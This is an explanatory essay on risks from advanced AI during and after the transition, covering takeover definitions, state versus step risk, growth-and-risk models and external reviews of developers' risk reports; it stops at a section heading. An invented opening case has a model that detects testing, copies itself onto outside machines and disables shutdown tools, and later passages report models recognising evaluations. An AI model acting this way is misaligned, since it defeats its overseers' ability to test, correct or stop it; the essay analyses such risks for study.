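# Risks During the Transition to Advanced AI and Risks in the World That Follows

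## What counts as the transition and what counts as the world after it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm in two periods. The first is the *transition*, when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it and society reorganises around the technology. The second is the *settled world* that follows, when the distribution of power, the main institutions and the role of AI have stopped changing fast. Researchers who study the largest risks from AI use some version of this division when they argue about how fast to build the technology and how dangerous the long-run future is, but they disagree about where to divide the two periods.

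Two invented cases show the contrast. In the first, a laboratory is a few months ahead of a rival. Its newest model behaves well in tests, though some staff suspect it can tell when they are testing it. A delay would let the rival take the lead, so the managers put the model to work on the laboratory's own research and security. The model copies itself onto outside machines and disables the tools for shutting it down, and nobody notices until it is too late to stop it.

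In the other case, every AI system does what its owner asks, and there is no accident. Firms hire AI instead of people because it is cheaper and better, and governments do the same. People live well on dividends and public payments, and elections continue. But a state that draws its revenue from AI profits has little need for its citizens. A century later, most people are richer than their great-grandparents, but none of them can change anything important about how their society runs.

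Published work describes similar examples of both cases. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, follows a race between the United States and China that could end with AI in charge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, discussed it with the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. The likelihood of a runaway model is not settled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which just over half of the respondents gave a probability of 10% or more to human inability to control future AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which considers empirical evidence rather than opinion, finds "weak plausibility" and advises continued monitoring as models become more autonomous.

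The slow loss of influence follows an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). Economies and states have so far needed people. Labour earns about 60% of US output and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so institutions have had reasons to serve human wants even when nobody forced them to. If AI does the work, those reasons go away, and strikes, votes and purchases lose much of their force too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not notice and stop this, because the companies that gain from replacing them can spend their gains on influencing politics and culture. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in this account furthers the decline, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This objection is a good reason to doubt that events would run so quietly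 for a hundred years, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could end in the same place.

### Superintelligence, alignment and takeover

Definitions of advanced AI usually compare systems with humans. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines *superintelligence* as a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a less demanding definition of superintelligence, a system vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. Years of development could separate systems that meet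 these two definitions, so even people who take superintelligence seriously may mean different dates when they talk about its arrival.

*Alignment* is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what the people responsible for it intend. Carlsmith considers the alignment problem solved when people have built superintelligent agents, can safely use their main abilities, and have not lost control in the process.

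Failure means *takeover*, which Carlsmith prefers to call loss of control. In a takeover, AI systems gain power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and gain so much that they become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. The systems need not act together. Many of them, with different goals, could escape control separately and keep fighting one another, and people would still lose control. Carlsmith excludes power that people hand over willingly, without manipulation or coercion. By his test, the runaway model counts as a takeover, but the century of fading influence does not, so long as no AI ever turns against its owner.

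Other definitions of losing control are broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down "a model", which could happen inside one company in an afternoon. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to people's ability to set and reach their own goals, so AI far below superintelligence can reduce it. Society could recover from many of these smaller losses of control, whereas a takeover in Carlsmith's sense leaves nobody able to organise a recovery.

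### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", in a passage that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* examines. Extinction is the most obvious way for this to happen. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a dystopia in which civilisation survives but stays stuck in a terrible form.

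If the slow loss of influence qualifies, it does so under the second half of the definition. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if living standards never fell below today's, humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources towards its own ends, which they regard as an enormous loss of potential.

However, Ord also wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024) disputes this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, arguing that smaller harms from AI could accumulate and weaken society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. The peaceful century doesn't include even a final shock, so anyone who counts it as an existential catastrophe has to reject Ord's requirement of a single decisive event.

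"Permanent" is better read as "almost certain to last" than as "impossible to undo". Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares definitions based on lost value with definitions based on lost potential, and the two can give different results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a stable world dictatorship that a revolution has a tiny chance of toppling. Strictly speaking, humanity would keep its potential under that regime but lose most of the value it could expect. It would be odd not to count the regime as permanent because of that tiny chance.

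### Where the transition ends

The transition has no clear starting point. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. The end is even harder to identify because there are at least three possible endpoints, which could be decades apart.

The simplest endpoint for the transition is the day someone builds superintelligence, a technical event that could be dated if people agreed on a bar. But much of the upheaval would then fall after the transition. One reason is that society needs time to reorganise around machines that can do its work. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten.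 Another reason is that AI development may continue past the first superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They think that if AI progress keeps accelerating, society may face a series of transformations instead of a single step.

A second candidate is the point at which someone has solved alignment, even for superintelligence. Carlsmith warns that AI itself could still be dangerous then, because one developer may have the solution while a rogue system is already loose, or while more powerful and less careful rivals keep racing. He therefore distinguishes solving the problem from "near-term safety", meaning no takeover in roughly the first few decades after superintelligence, and from "permanent safety". A technical solution also doesn't determine what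 the system's owners will ask for. According to *The governance problem and the pretty good x-risk*, aligned superintelligence is good only to the extent that its operator wants good things.

The most demanding candidate for the end of the transition also requires reasonably good and stable global governance. On this standard, the transition ends in *existential security*, a condition in which the chance of an existential catastrophe in any given year is very low and stays low. According to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, an important hypothesis among people who worry about existential risk is that the risk is high now but will fall to very low levels if humanity gets through a perilous period. If "getting through" means reaching existential security, the hypothesis is true by definition, and the real question becomes whether humanity will ever reach it.

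The philosopher William MacAskill had to choose an end point for the transition in a draft that he posted for comments. He argued that a disaster after the arrival of advanced AI could set civilisation back a century or more, so that people would have to develop AI again. He originally ended the first attempt at aligned superintelligence plus reasonably good global governance. A reader objected that most of the essay concerned disasters after AGI, which is a much lower bar, and that the case for further disasters looks far weaker once good governance is in place. MacAskill agreed and moved the end point to when alignment for superintelligence is solved, which he expected to happen before good governance. Another commenter doubted that order, since either achievement would make the other easier.

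Some disagreements about how safe the later world will be are really disagreements about when it begins. If several states have aligned superintelligence but no working agreement among themselves, they might fight a nuclear war ten years later. That war would count as part of the transition under MacAskill's first wording, but as part of the later world under the corrected wording. The correction doesn't change how likely the war is, but it lowers the total risk assigned to the transition and raises the total assigned to the later world.

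Defining the settled world by the pace of change leaves open whether it is safe. Power, institutions and the role of AI can all be stable in a world that is heavily armed, badly run or ruled by one family. The definition is vague, though, because nobody will be able to name the year in which change slowed down. Change might also never slow much. Researchers are studying whether a civilisation with AGI has stable states. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports that Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, and colleagues convened a workshop on "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria" in July 2025.

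### When the cause, the point of no return and the harm fall

Even if people agreed on when the transition ends, some risks would span that point. Any risk has three dates: when its cause occurs, when the outcome becomes irreversible, and when people feel the harm. These dates can be years or centuries apart.

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people who want to prevent a takeover should care about the point of no return, which may come years before AI governs anybody. In one of his examples, a superhuman agent is still confined to its developer's computers. Nobody knows how to align it, other groups will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Conquest may take years more, but it is already too late to prevent it. In another example, AI is weak at everything except persuasion, and public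 debate has become so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

Kokotajlo dates the point of no return to when people who work on reducing AI risk lose their influence. This is narrower than irreversibility for everyone, because a government or a lucky accident might still change the outcome after that. He also allows that they may lose influence gradually, over several years, in which case any single date is an approximation.

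The table sorts four examples by their three dates.

| Risk | Cause | Point of no return | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model escapes during a race | Transition | Transition, perhaps before anyone notices | Transition, within months or years |
| People slowly lose all influence | Transition, as AI begins to replace them | Unclear: late transition or settled world | Mostly settled world |
| A few powers claim most resources in space | Transition, when states set the rules | When the first claimants are too strong to dislodge | Settled world, perhaps centuries later |
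| Stable powers fight an all-out nuclear war | Settled world | Settled world, within days | Settled world, at once |

The row on space shows why the middle date has its own column. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about the governance of space and making new global agreements explicitly temporary. Both measures push back the point of no return, which gives people longer to discover and correct mistakes, though neither removes the cause of a bad outcome.

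The nuclear row is harder to classify than it looks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an AI-driven industrial boom could let states multiply their arsenals many times over. If they did so during the transition and went to war two centuries later, the transition would be part of the cause, and how large a part would depend on how far back one traces it. The point of no return is usually the date that matters for deciding when to act, while the date of the harm matters for understanding what life in the settled world will be like.

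"Transitional" describes a risk's place in a sequence of events, not its calendar date. Genewein and colleagues allow that AI may run into limits by the end of the decade and that human-level systems may take longer than a few years. If those systems arrived in 2060, all the risks of moving beyond them would be decades away. Meanwhile, AI already causes harm, and a present harm need not depend on any move towards superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes risks that are materialising now, with documented cases, from others that remain uncertain but could be severe.

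A takeover during the transition would outlast it, even though the word "transitional" also suggests something temporary, as when an economist calls a spell of unemployment transitional. *State vs. step risk* distinguishes *state risk*, which grows with the time spent in a condition, from *step risk*, which comes from making a particular change. The transition contains both, so a transitional risk may or may not grow with time. A cyberattack that shuts down a city's hospitals for a day and an AI system that kills everyone can both happen in the same year of the transition, but only the second is an existential catastrophe.

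## How risk adds up over time and with each step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state risk and step risk in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), although *State vs. step risk* notes that some mentions are older. Ord took it up in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*, where he calls step risk "transition risk". Natural dangers are mostly state risks. An asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it can arrive. People who face a state risk have a reason to end it soon. A step risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait, because its size doesn't usually depend on how long the transition takes.

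During the transition, each more powerful model that a laboratory trains is a step with its own risk, while the models already in use and the nuclear arsenals of rival countries add risk every month. A settled world faces mostly this second kind, called state risk, though a late discovery could still force it to take another step.

### From a hazard rate to a chance of survival

Yearly probabilities don't add up: a 1% risk every year for 200 years isn't a 200% risk. Hazard rates do add up. If d(t) is the hazard rate at time t, cumulative risk X is the area under its curve:

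X = ∫ d(t) dt

If the cumulative risk over a period is X, the chance that the catastrophe doesn't happen in that period is e^(−X). This is because surviving a century means surviving every short interval in it, and multiplying many survival probabilities, each slightly below one, gives e^(−X). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts a year. The cumulative risk is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. Cumulative risk and probability are close when risk is small, but the gap widens as risk grows. For example, a 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.386.

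Civilisation can survive forever only if X, the total hazard accumulated over time, stays finite. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year leaves a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting ten thousand. If the hazard started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, X would never exceed about 0.14, and the chance of surviving forever would be 87%. If the hazard instead fell more slowly, to a half of its starting level after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three and so on, X would grow without limit, and civilisation would have a 40% chance of lasting a million years but no chance of lasting forever.

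A step risk is added to X all at once. A one-off risk of 10% adds 0.105, about as much as 105 years of risk at 0.1% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is less than one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, a 10% risk would take more than 90,000 years to build up.

Conversions like these matter for arguments about timing. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he considered the state risks of the world before advanced AI low relative to the step risk from AI. This was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable, since waiting adds little danger when state risks are low. The discussion also summarises disagreements from Kenzi Amodei, who pointed to the "Great Filter", the unknown obstacle that may explain why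 no other civilisation is visible. If such an obstacle lies ahead and isn't AI, waiting may be more dangerous than it looks.

### A passage that contains both

Suppose that the step to advanced AI carries a one-off risk of 10%, and that conditions during the transition, such as an arms race, add a hazard of 2% a year. If the transition takes five years, the chance of surviving it is 0.9 × e^(−0.1), so the total risk is about 18.6%. If it takes ten years, the total risk is about 26.3%. The five extra years account for all of the increase, because the one-off risk is still 10%.

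A ten-year transition can still be safer than a five-year one if people use the extra time to make the step less dangerous. The last column of the table shows how low the step risk would have to fall for the total risk over ten years to be no higher than over five.

| Yearly state hazard | Total risk over five years | Total risk over ten years | Step risk at which ten years is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
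| 0.2% | 10.9% | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 14.4% | 18.6% | 5.4% |
| 2% | 18.6% | 26.3% | 0.5% |

If a step carries a 10% risk and the state hazard is 0.2% a year, a small reduction in the step risk is enough to justify a five-year delay. At 2% a year, the delay would have to remove nearly all of the step risk. Above about 2.1%, even removing all of it would not be enough, and the delay would be justified only if it also lowered the state hazard. People who agree on the step risk can therefore disagree completely about whether to slow down because their estimates of the state hazard differ by a factor of ten.

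Gan applies this accounting to an AI takeoff, the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In a takeoff, state hazard comes from operating a model of a given ability, since each month of use gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan assumes that a takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Both figures are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan notes that the medians in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%.

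Gan assumes that state risk and step risk each contribute half of the hazard. If every stage took twice as long and nobody learned anything more about safety, the state risk would double and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 87.5%. If the takeoff happened in an instant, the state risk would vanish, but the step risk would still leave a 50% chance of catastrophe.

Extra time helps in this scenario because safety research reduces both sources of hazard, and the knowledge it builds protects every later model. A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.018 to cumulative risk, since the first model isn't very dangerous, and the year of research removes nearly two thirds of the hazard that follows. The probability of catastrophe drops to 40%. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan chose a value that would produce 40%, the AI Futures Project's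 own figure for a regulated takeoff, so the calculation explains how extra time reduces risk but isn't evidence for that figure.

Safety research doesn't have to delay AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from a laboratory's customers to safety research. Every new capability would still arrive on its original date, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%.

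### Why faster progress can lower state risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster progress in technology as a whole usually lowers cumulative risk, even if the hazard rate rises for a while.

In the simplest version of their model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. That level covers dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, together with protective ones, such as making vaccines quickly. Technology keeps advancing, so the world passes through each level exactly once. This allows a change of variables. Instead of adding up risk over dates, one can add it up over levels of technology:

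X = ∫ d(A) × (1 / speed at A) dA

The term in brackets is the time spent per unit of progress. Suppose the hazard is 0.5% a year at some levels of technology and crossing them takes 40 years. Those levels then contribute 0.2 to X. If technology moves twice as fast, the yearly hazard at each level stays the same, but the crossing takes 20 years and contributes 0.1.

A temporary acceleration squeezes part of the curve of hazard against time into fewer years and moves everything after it to an earlier date. This shrinks the area under the curve, which is the cumulative hazard, provided that the area was finite to begin with. People living through the acceleration could easily think that it was increasing the total, because the riskier levels arrive sooner and the hazard rate rises faster than it would have done.

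If the area under the hazard curve is infinite, a catastrophe will eventually happen, and a temporary acceleration does not change that. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make an infinite area finite. Permanent stagnation makes the area infinite, because the hazard rate stays fixed at some level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but humanity would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century, and enough repetitions of the shock would presumably end in disaster.

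One commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objected that the world may now be at the foot of a "risk mountain". If the hazard is low today but would rise very high before falling, stopping technological progress might be better than continuing. The strength of this objection depends on how far into the future one cares about. Suppose that the hazard today is 0.01% a year, and that continuing carries a total risk of 40% before the world reaches safety. Stopping gives a 90% chance of surviving the next thousand years but almost no chance of surviving a hundred thousand, while continuing gives a 60% chance of surviving either period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) note in conference slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology. This is surprising, since calls for slower progress often appeal to the long-term future.

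The argument assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up together. In practice, governments can promote vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer, and doing so may well improve safety more than any change in overall speed. Protection may also develop at its own pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a policy term that shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2), regardless of how fast technology grows. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, so the hazard at time t is (1 + t)^(k−2).

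When k is below 1, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k). The faster path, with k at 0.5 instead of 0.2, raises cumulative risk from 1.25 to 2 and lowers the chance of survival from 29% to 14%. Once k reaches 1, cumulative risk is infinite and survival is impossible. Technology gets more dangerous before the protections are ready, and hurrying through the dangerous levels doesn't help because the later levels are worse.

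For AI, this counterexample may be closer to reality than the simple model. Legislatures, treaties and inspection agencies take years to set up, and a faster AI industry doesn't automatically make them faster. But if AI systems did most of the safety research, protection would speed up along with capability.

### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Going faster through the dangerous levels is attractive only if safer ones lie beyond them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, expecting that trend to reverse may look naive. They cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without a strong defence.

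Their own defence is that safety is a luxury, which people buy more of as they get richer. This pattern resembles the environmental *Kuznets curve*, on which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than extra goods. Aschenbrenner had already derived such a curve for existential risk in a draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019).

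In the later model, the level of technology, A, sets the most that society could consume. A planner chooses what fraction x of this to consume and gives up the rest to reduce risk, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The hazard rate is a constant times A^α × x^β. Both α and β are positive, so better technology raises the hazard if policy stays the same, and consuming a smaller fraction lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is larger than α, so society can always lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety.

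At first people are poor enough that extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety, so the planner sacrifices no output for safety and the hazard rises. Later, extra consumption adds little to anyone's life, and the future they could lose is more valuable. From then on the planner sacrifices a growing share of output, and the hazard eventually falls.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, which is fast enough. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence for values above 1.

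In a simulation of the model with γ at 1.5, economic growth of 2% a year and a hazard today of about 0.1% a year, the hazard rises by 2% a year until around 2049 and then falls. The chance of surviving from today onward is about 65%. The model's formula implies that the decline eventually slows to only 0.4% a year, so most of the cumulative risk comes after the peak. The perils can therefore last for centuries, even in a model that supports the time of perils hypothesis.

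In the simulation, a sudden jump that brought forward ten years of technology would raise the chance of survival by roughly 0.7 percentage points. A one-off risk of 1.1% from the jump itself would cancel that gain. Anyone using the model to justify rushing superintelligence would therefore need to show that the jump's risk is below 1.1%, which is difficult for such an unfamiliar technology.

The assumption of good policy is at least as important. The planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future, but has to weigh safety against consumption correctly and act on the result. Rival states or companies may fail to do so, because each bears the burden of its own caution while everyone shares the benefit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) mentions that a lack of coordination could keep the curve from turning down, and examines cases in which the hazard rises with consumption. In one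 case, the hazard grows with the logarithm of consumption, so under steady economic growth it would rise by the same amount every year and cumulative risk would grow without limit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result. They add that the model is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth makes the planner's world safer mainly through stricter regulation.

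### When progress itself is dangerous

So far in their model, danger has come only from the technology that exists. To include step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard depend on how fast technology is advancing:

d = (rate of progress)^z × f(A)

The function f(A) allows some discoveries to be more dangerous than others. Adding up risk over levels of technology again means dividing by the rate of progress, so each level contributes (rate of progress)^(z−1) × f(A) to cumulative risk. The effect of faster progress depends on whether z is below, equal to or above 1.

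- **z below 1:** Faster progress lowers cumulative risk. If z is 0.5, doubling the pace multiplies the risk of crossing a given range of technology by about 0.71. If z is 0, speed has no effect on the hazard rate, and the formula describes pure state risk.
- **z equal to 1:** Pace makes no difference. The economist Charles Jones uses this assumption in a "Russian roulette" model of innovation, in which each new technology is one pull of the trigger. Pulling faster brings the shots closer together without changing the danger of any of them.
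- **z above 1:** Faster progress raises cumulative risk. If z is 1.5, doubling the pace multiplies it by about 1.41. This could happen if a laboratory trained three models at once and so had no chance to learn from the first one's failures before building the others.

If all the danger comes from steps, a permanent stop is the safest choice because the later steps never happen. A slowdown that still leads to the same technologies only postpones those steps, and it saves nobody if z is 1.

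Most real situations combine state and step risk. The revised paper covers this case in a passage quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary. When z is above 1, acceleration reduces state risk but increases step risk, so the safest speed may be finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. For example, suppose z equals 2, and let s be the state hazard at some level of technology, v the speed of progress and c the danger of the steps. Crossing the level then contributes s/v + c × v to cumulative risk, and this sum is smallest when v equals the square root of s/c. If the state hazard falls to a quarter of its value, the safest speed falls by half.

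In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk, while above it society has to trade consumption against safety. This conclusion is about technology in general and doesn't establish whether the AI industry is now moving faster or slower than the safest speed.

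In the model, good policy strengthens the case for speed. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk if z is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). If β and γ are both 2, for example, the limit is 3 instead of 1. This is partly because one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new pathogens protects against every biology project under way. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the savings from sharing.

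Nobody knows the value of z for AI. Gan's model in effect sets it to 1, because step hazard depends on how far AI advances and not on how fast. A slowdown can still help in that model, because safety knowledge accumulates over time and some of it will be ready before the most dangerous steps. Opponents of a slowdown therefore need to show that z is 1 or lower, and also that either the extra time would produce little protection or the state risk of waiting outweighs that protection.

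### Falling in while raising the sail

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt illustrates the distinction with a boat. A sailor might fall off the side at any time, which is a state risk, or might fall in while putting up the sail, which is a step risk. Cotton-Barratt thinks most AI risk is step risk. The crew has to put up the sail only once, so a high risk this century doesn't mean the risk will stay high forever.

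Uncertainty about when a one-time risk will occur can make it look permanent. In Cotton-Barratt's example, raising the sail carries a 50% risk of disaster and everything else is safe, but nobody knows in which century the attempt will come. The chance of an attempt in the next century is one in three, and it shrinks gradually with every century that passes without one. The risk of disaster is therefore one in six for the next century, and still about 0.01% for a century ten thousand years away. There is only one dangerous event, and half of all possible futures get through it safely, but someone who saw only these figures might conclude that danger fades slowly over thousands of years.

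A critic replied that nuclear weapons don't fit this picture. Their invention was a step, but they then became a permanent hazard that rises and falls with relations between countries. The critic saw no reason for future technologies to behave differently. Cotton-Barratt agreed that nuclear risk is better understood as a state risk, but still held that most AI risk is step risk. He added that a freak wave might sweep a sailor overboard during the minutes it takes to raise the sail. That would be a state risk inside a step, much like the 2% yearly hazard in the ten-year passage example.

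The nuclear example also weakens an inference in *State vs. step risk*. The inference is that natural dangers tend to be state risks and man-made dangers step risks, so if most existential risk is man-made, most of it must come from steps. Nuclear arsenals are man-made, yet the risk from them accumulates for as long as they exist. Whether something counts as a state risk or a step risk can also depend on the timescale. If states abolished their arsenals in 2100, a historian a thousand years later might describe the whole nuclear age as one dangerous step.

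Whether AI is more like the sail or the bomb depends largely on how much hazard remains once development stops. Gan's main scenario counts no hazard after the takeoff, on the assumption that an AI still under human control by then could help align its successors. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing firms, includes a variant in which the hazard stays at the level set by the most advanced technology built so far. In that variant, halting development would leave the hazard in place for as long as the technology remained. Even at only 0.1% a year, it would add up to the equivalent of another 10% step about every 105 years.

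## Dangers that come from the passage itself

A danger is transitional if it exists because something is changing. Two countries with equally powerful AI might coexist for centuries, but the years when one is about to overtake the other are dangerous for both. Arguments about AI rely on four such mechanisms: models improve faster than people can check them, competitors cut safety to keep up, the balance of power shifts, and institutions run out of time to decide. Any of the four could end, but it could also do lasting damage.

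### Models that improve faster than the checks on them

This mechanism starts when a model becomes able to do serious harm and its developer can no longer find out by testing whether it would. Until then, the model's weakness protects people, because it can't carry out long plans, including harmful ones. The mechanism ends if developers find alignment and testing methods that keep working as models improve, or if models stop improving. It becomes permanent if a misaligned model takes control. It could also become permanent less visibly, if developers rely on a subtly misaligned model to design its successors and their tests, so that the flaw carries over from one generation to the next.

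Developers still rely heavily on their models' limited capabilities for safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to do harm unnoticed. The report, which covers the period up to 15 July 2026, lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

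METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of that rating in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

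Safety that depends on limited capabilities lasts only until models become more capable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on limited capabilities, and Anthropic claimed only that its assessment would hold for later models within a specified scope. New models can quickly fall outside such a scope. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, twice the estimate for the previous leader, which was two months old. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company at regular intervals looks much more promising than assessing each model once, at its public release.

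Tests also become less informative as models improve. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, which means that models score so close to the maximum that the tests could not distinguish a better model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested.

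How long models stay weak depends on how fast they improve. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

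METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be crossed before the risk becomes high. In May, METR (2026) had objected that Anthropic's previous risk report missed the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all the research itself. By November METR was measuring such an acceleration, though its researchers also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

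### Where safety costs the most

The *safety tax* is the extra staff, computing power and time needed to align and check a model, compared with building an equally capable one without regard to safety. Cotton-Barratt, whose boat example illustrated step risk, treats the tax as a function that gives the extra resources needed at each level of capability, though people often talk about it as a single number.

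Let T(a) be the safety tax at capability a, and P(a) what developers actually put towards safety at that level. In the simplest model, a system is unsafe whenever P(a) is less than T(a). Falling short at one level on the way up could then be enough for a catastrophe, so the average tax matters less than it might seem.

The curve probably starts near zero, since weak systems do little harm and developers can correct their mistakes. The tax may peak around human level or slightly above it. Systems at that level could be the first able to deceive their testers, and people would have to align them without help from any AI they trusted. If they succeeded, the aligned systems could do much of the safety work on their successors, and the tax would fall. But the peak may instead come far above human level. Methods that depend on people judging a model's work could hold up well until no one can understand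 the work, in which case the tax would look manageable for years and then rise steeply.

The table gives invented figures for both cases, as a share of the cost of building each system. The four taxes have the same total in both cases, and developers fall short only once, by 20 percentage points.

| Capability of the system | What developers pay | Tax with an early peak | Tax with a late peak |
|---|---|---|---|
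| Below human level | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| About human level | 20% | 40% | 15% |
| Somewhat beyond | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Far beyond | 35% | 25% | 55% |

Total risk might well be the same whether the peak is early or late, but the two cases call for different action. If the peak is early, the most valuable safety research is whatever people can finish in the next few years, and any spare time should go to the systems just ahead. If the peak is late, doubling the safety budget for human-level systems would mostly pay for protection they already have. It would be better to make those systems trustworthy enough to help with the harder problem, and to save money and political goodwill, including any support for a pause, until they are needed. An estimate of total risk helps people decide how much effort AI safety deserves, but those who already agree that it deserves a lot still need to know where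 the peak is.

Nobody has measured this curve. The October verdict of Jurkovic and colleagues suggests that Anthropic's July models were still on its low part, where keeping models safe takes little effort because they are weak, so the verdict is poor evidence of how high the curve goes. If the November estimate is right and the pace has doubled, developers have half as long to cross any given stretch of the curve, and they must fit the same safety research into that time unless AI speeds up the research too.

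### Competitors who cut safety

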